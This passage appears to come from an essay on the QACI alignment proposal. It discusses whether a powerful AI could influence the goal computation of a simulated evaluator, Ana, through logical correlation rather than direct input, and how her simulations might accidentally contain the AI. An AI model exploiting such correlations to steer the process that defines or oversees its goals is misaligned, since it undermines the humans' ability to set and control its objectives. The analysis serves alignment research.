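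QACI makes it easier for Ana not to look, because she scores every possible action and doesn't have to predict which one the AI will take. Leake also says that the AI can't steer the goal's result, because the goal is a deterministic calculation with no input. This rules out ordinary interference, but two calculators running the same program give matching answers without any input from each other. Ana can still look, because the calculations in her reply can use the observations, which may include the AI's code.

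She could also model the AI by accident. If she looks for companions in the constructed setting by simulating a world like Earth, and runs the simulation past the date of the launch, it may contain the AI. She would have to stop the simulation before that date and watch for other powerful AIs that might appear earlier.
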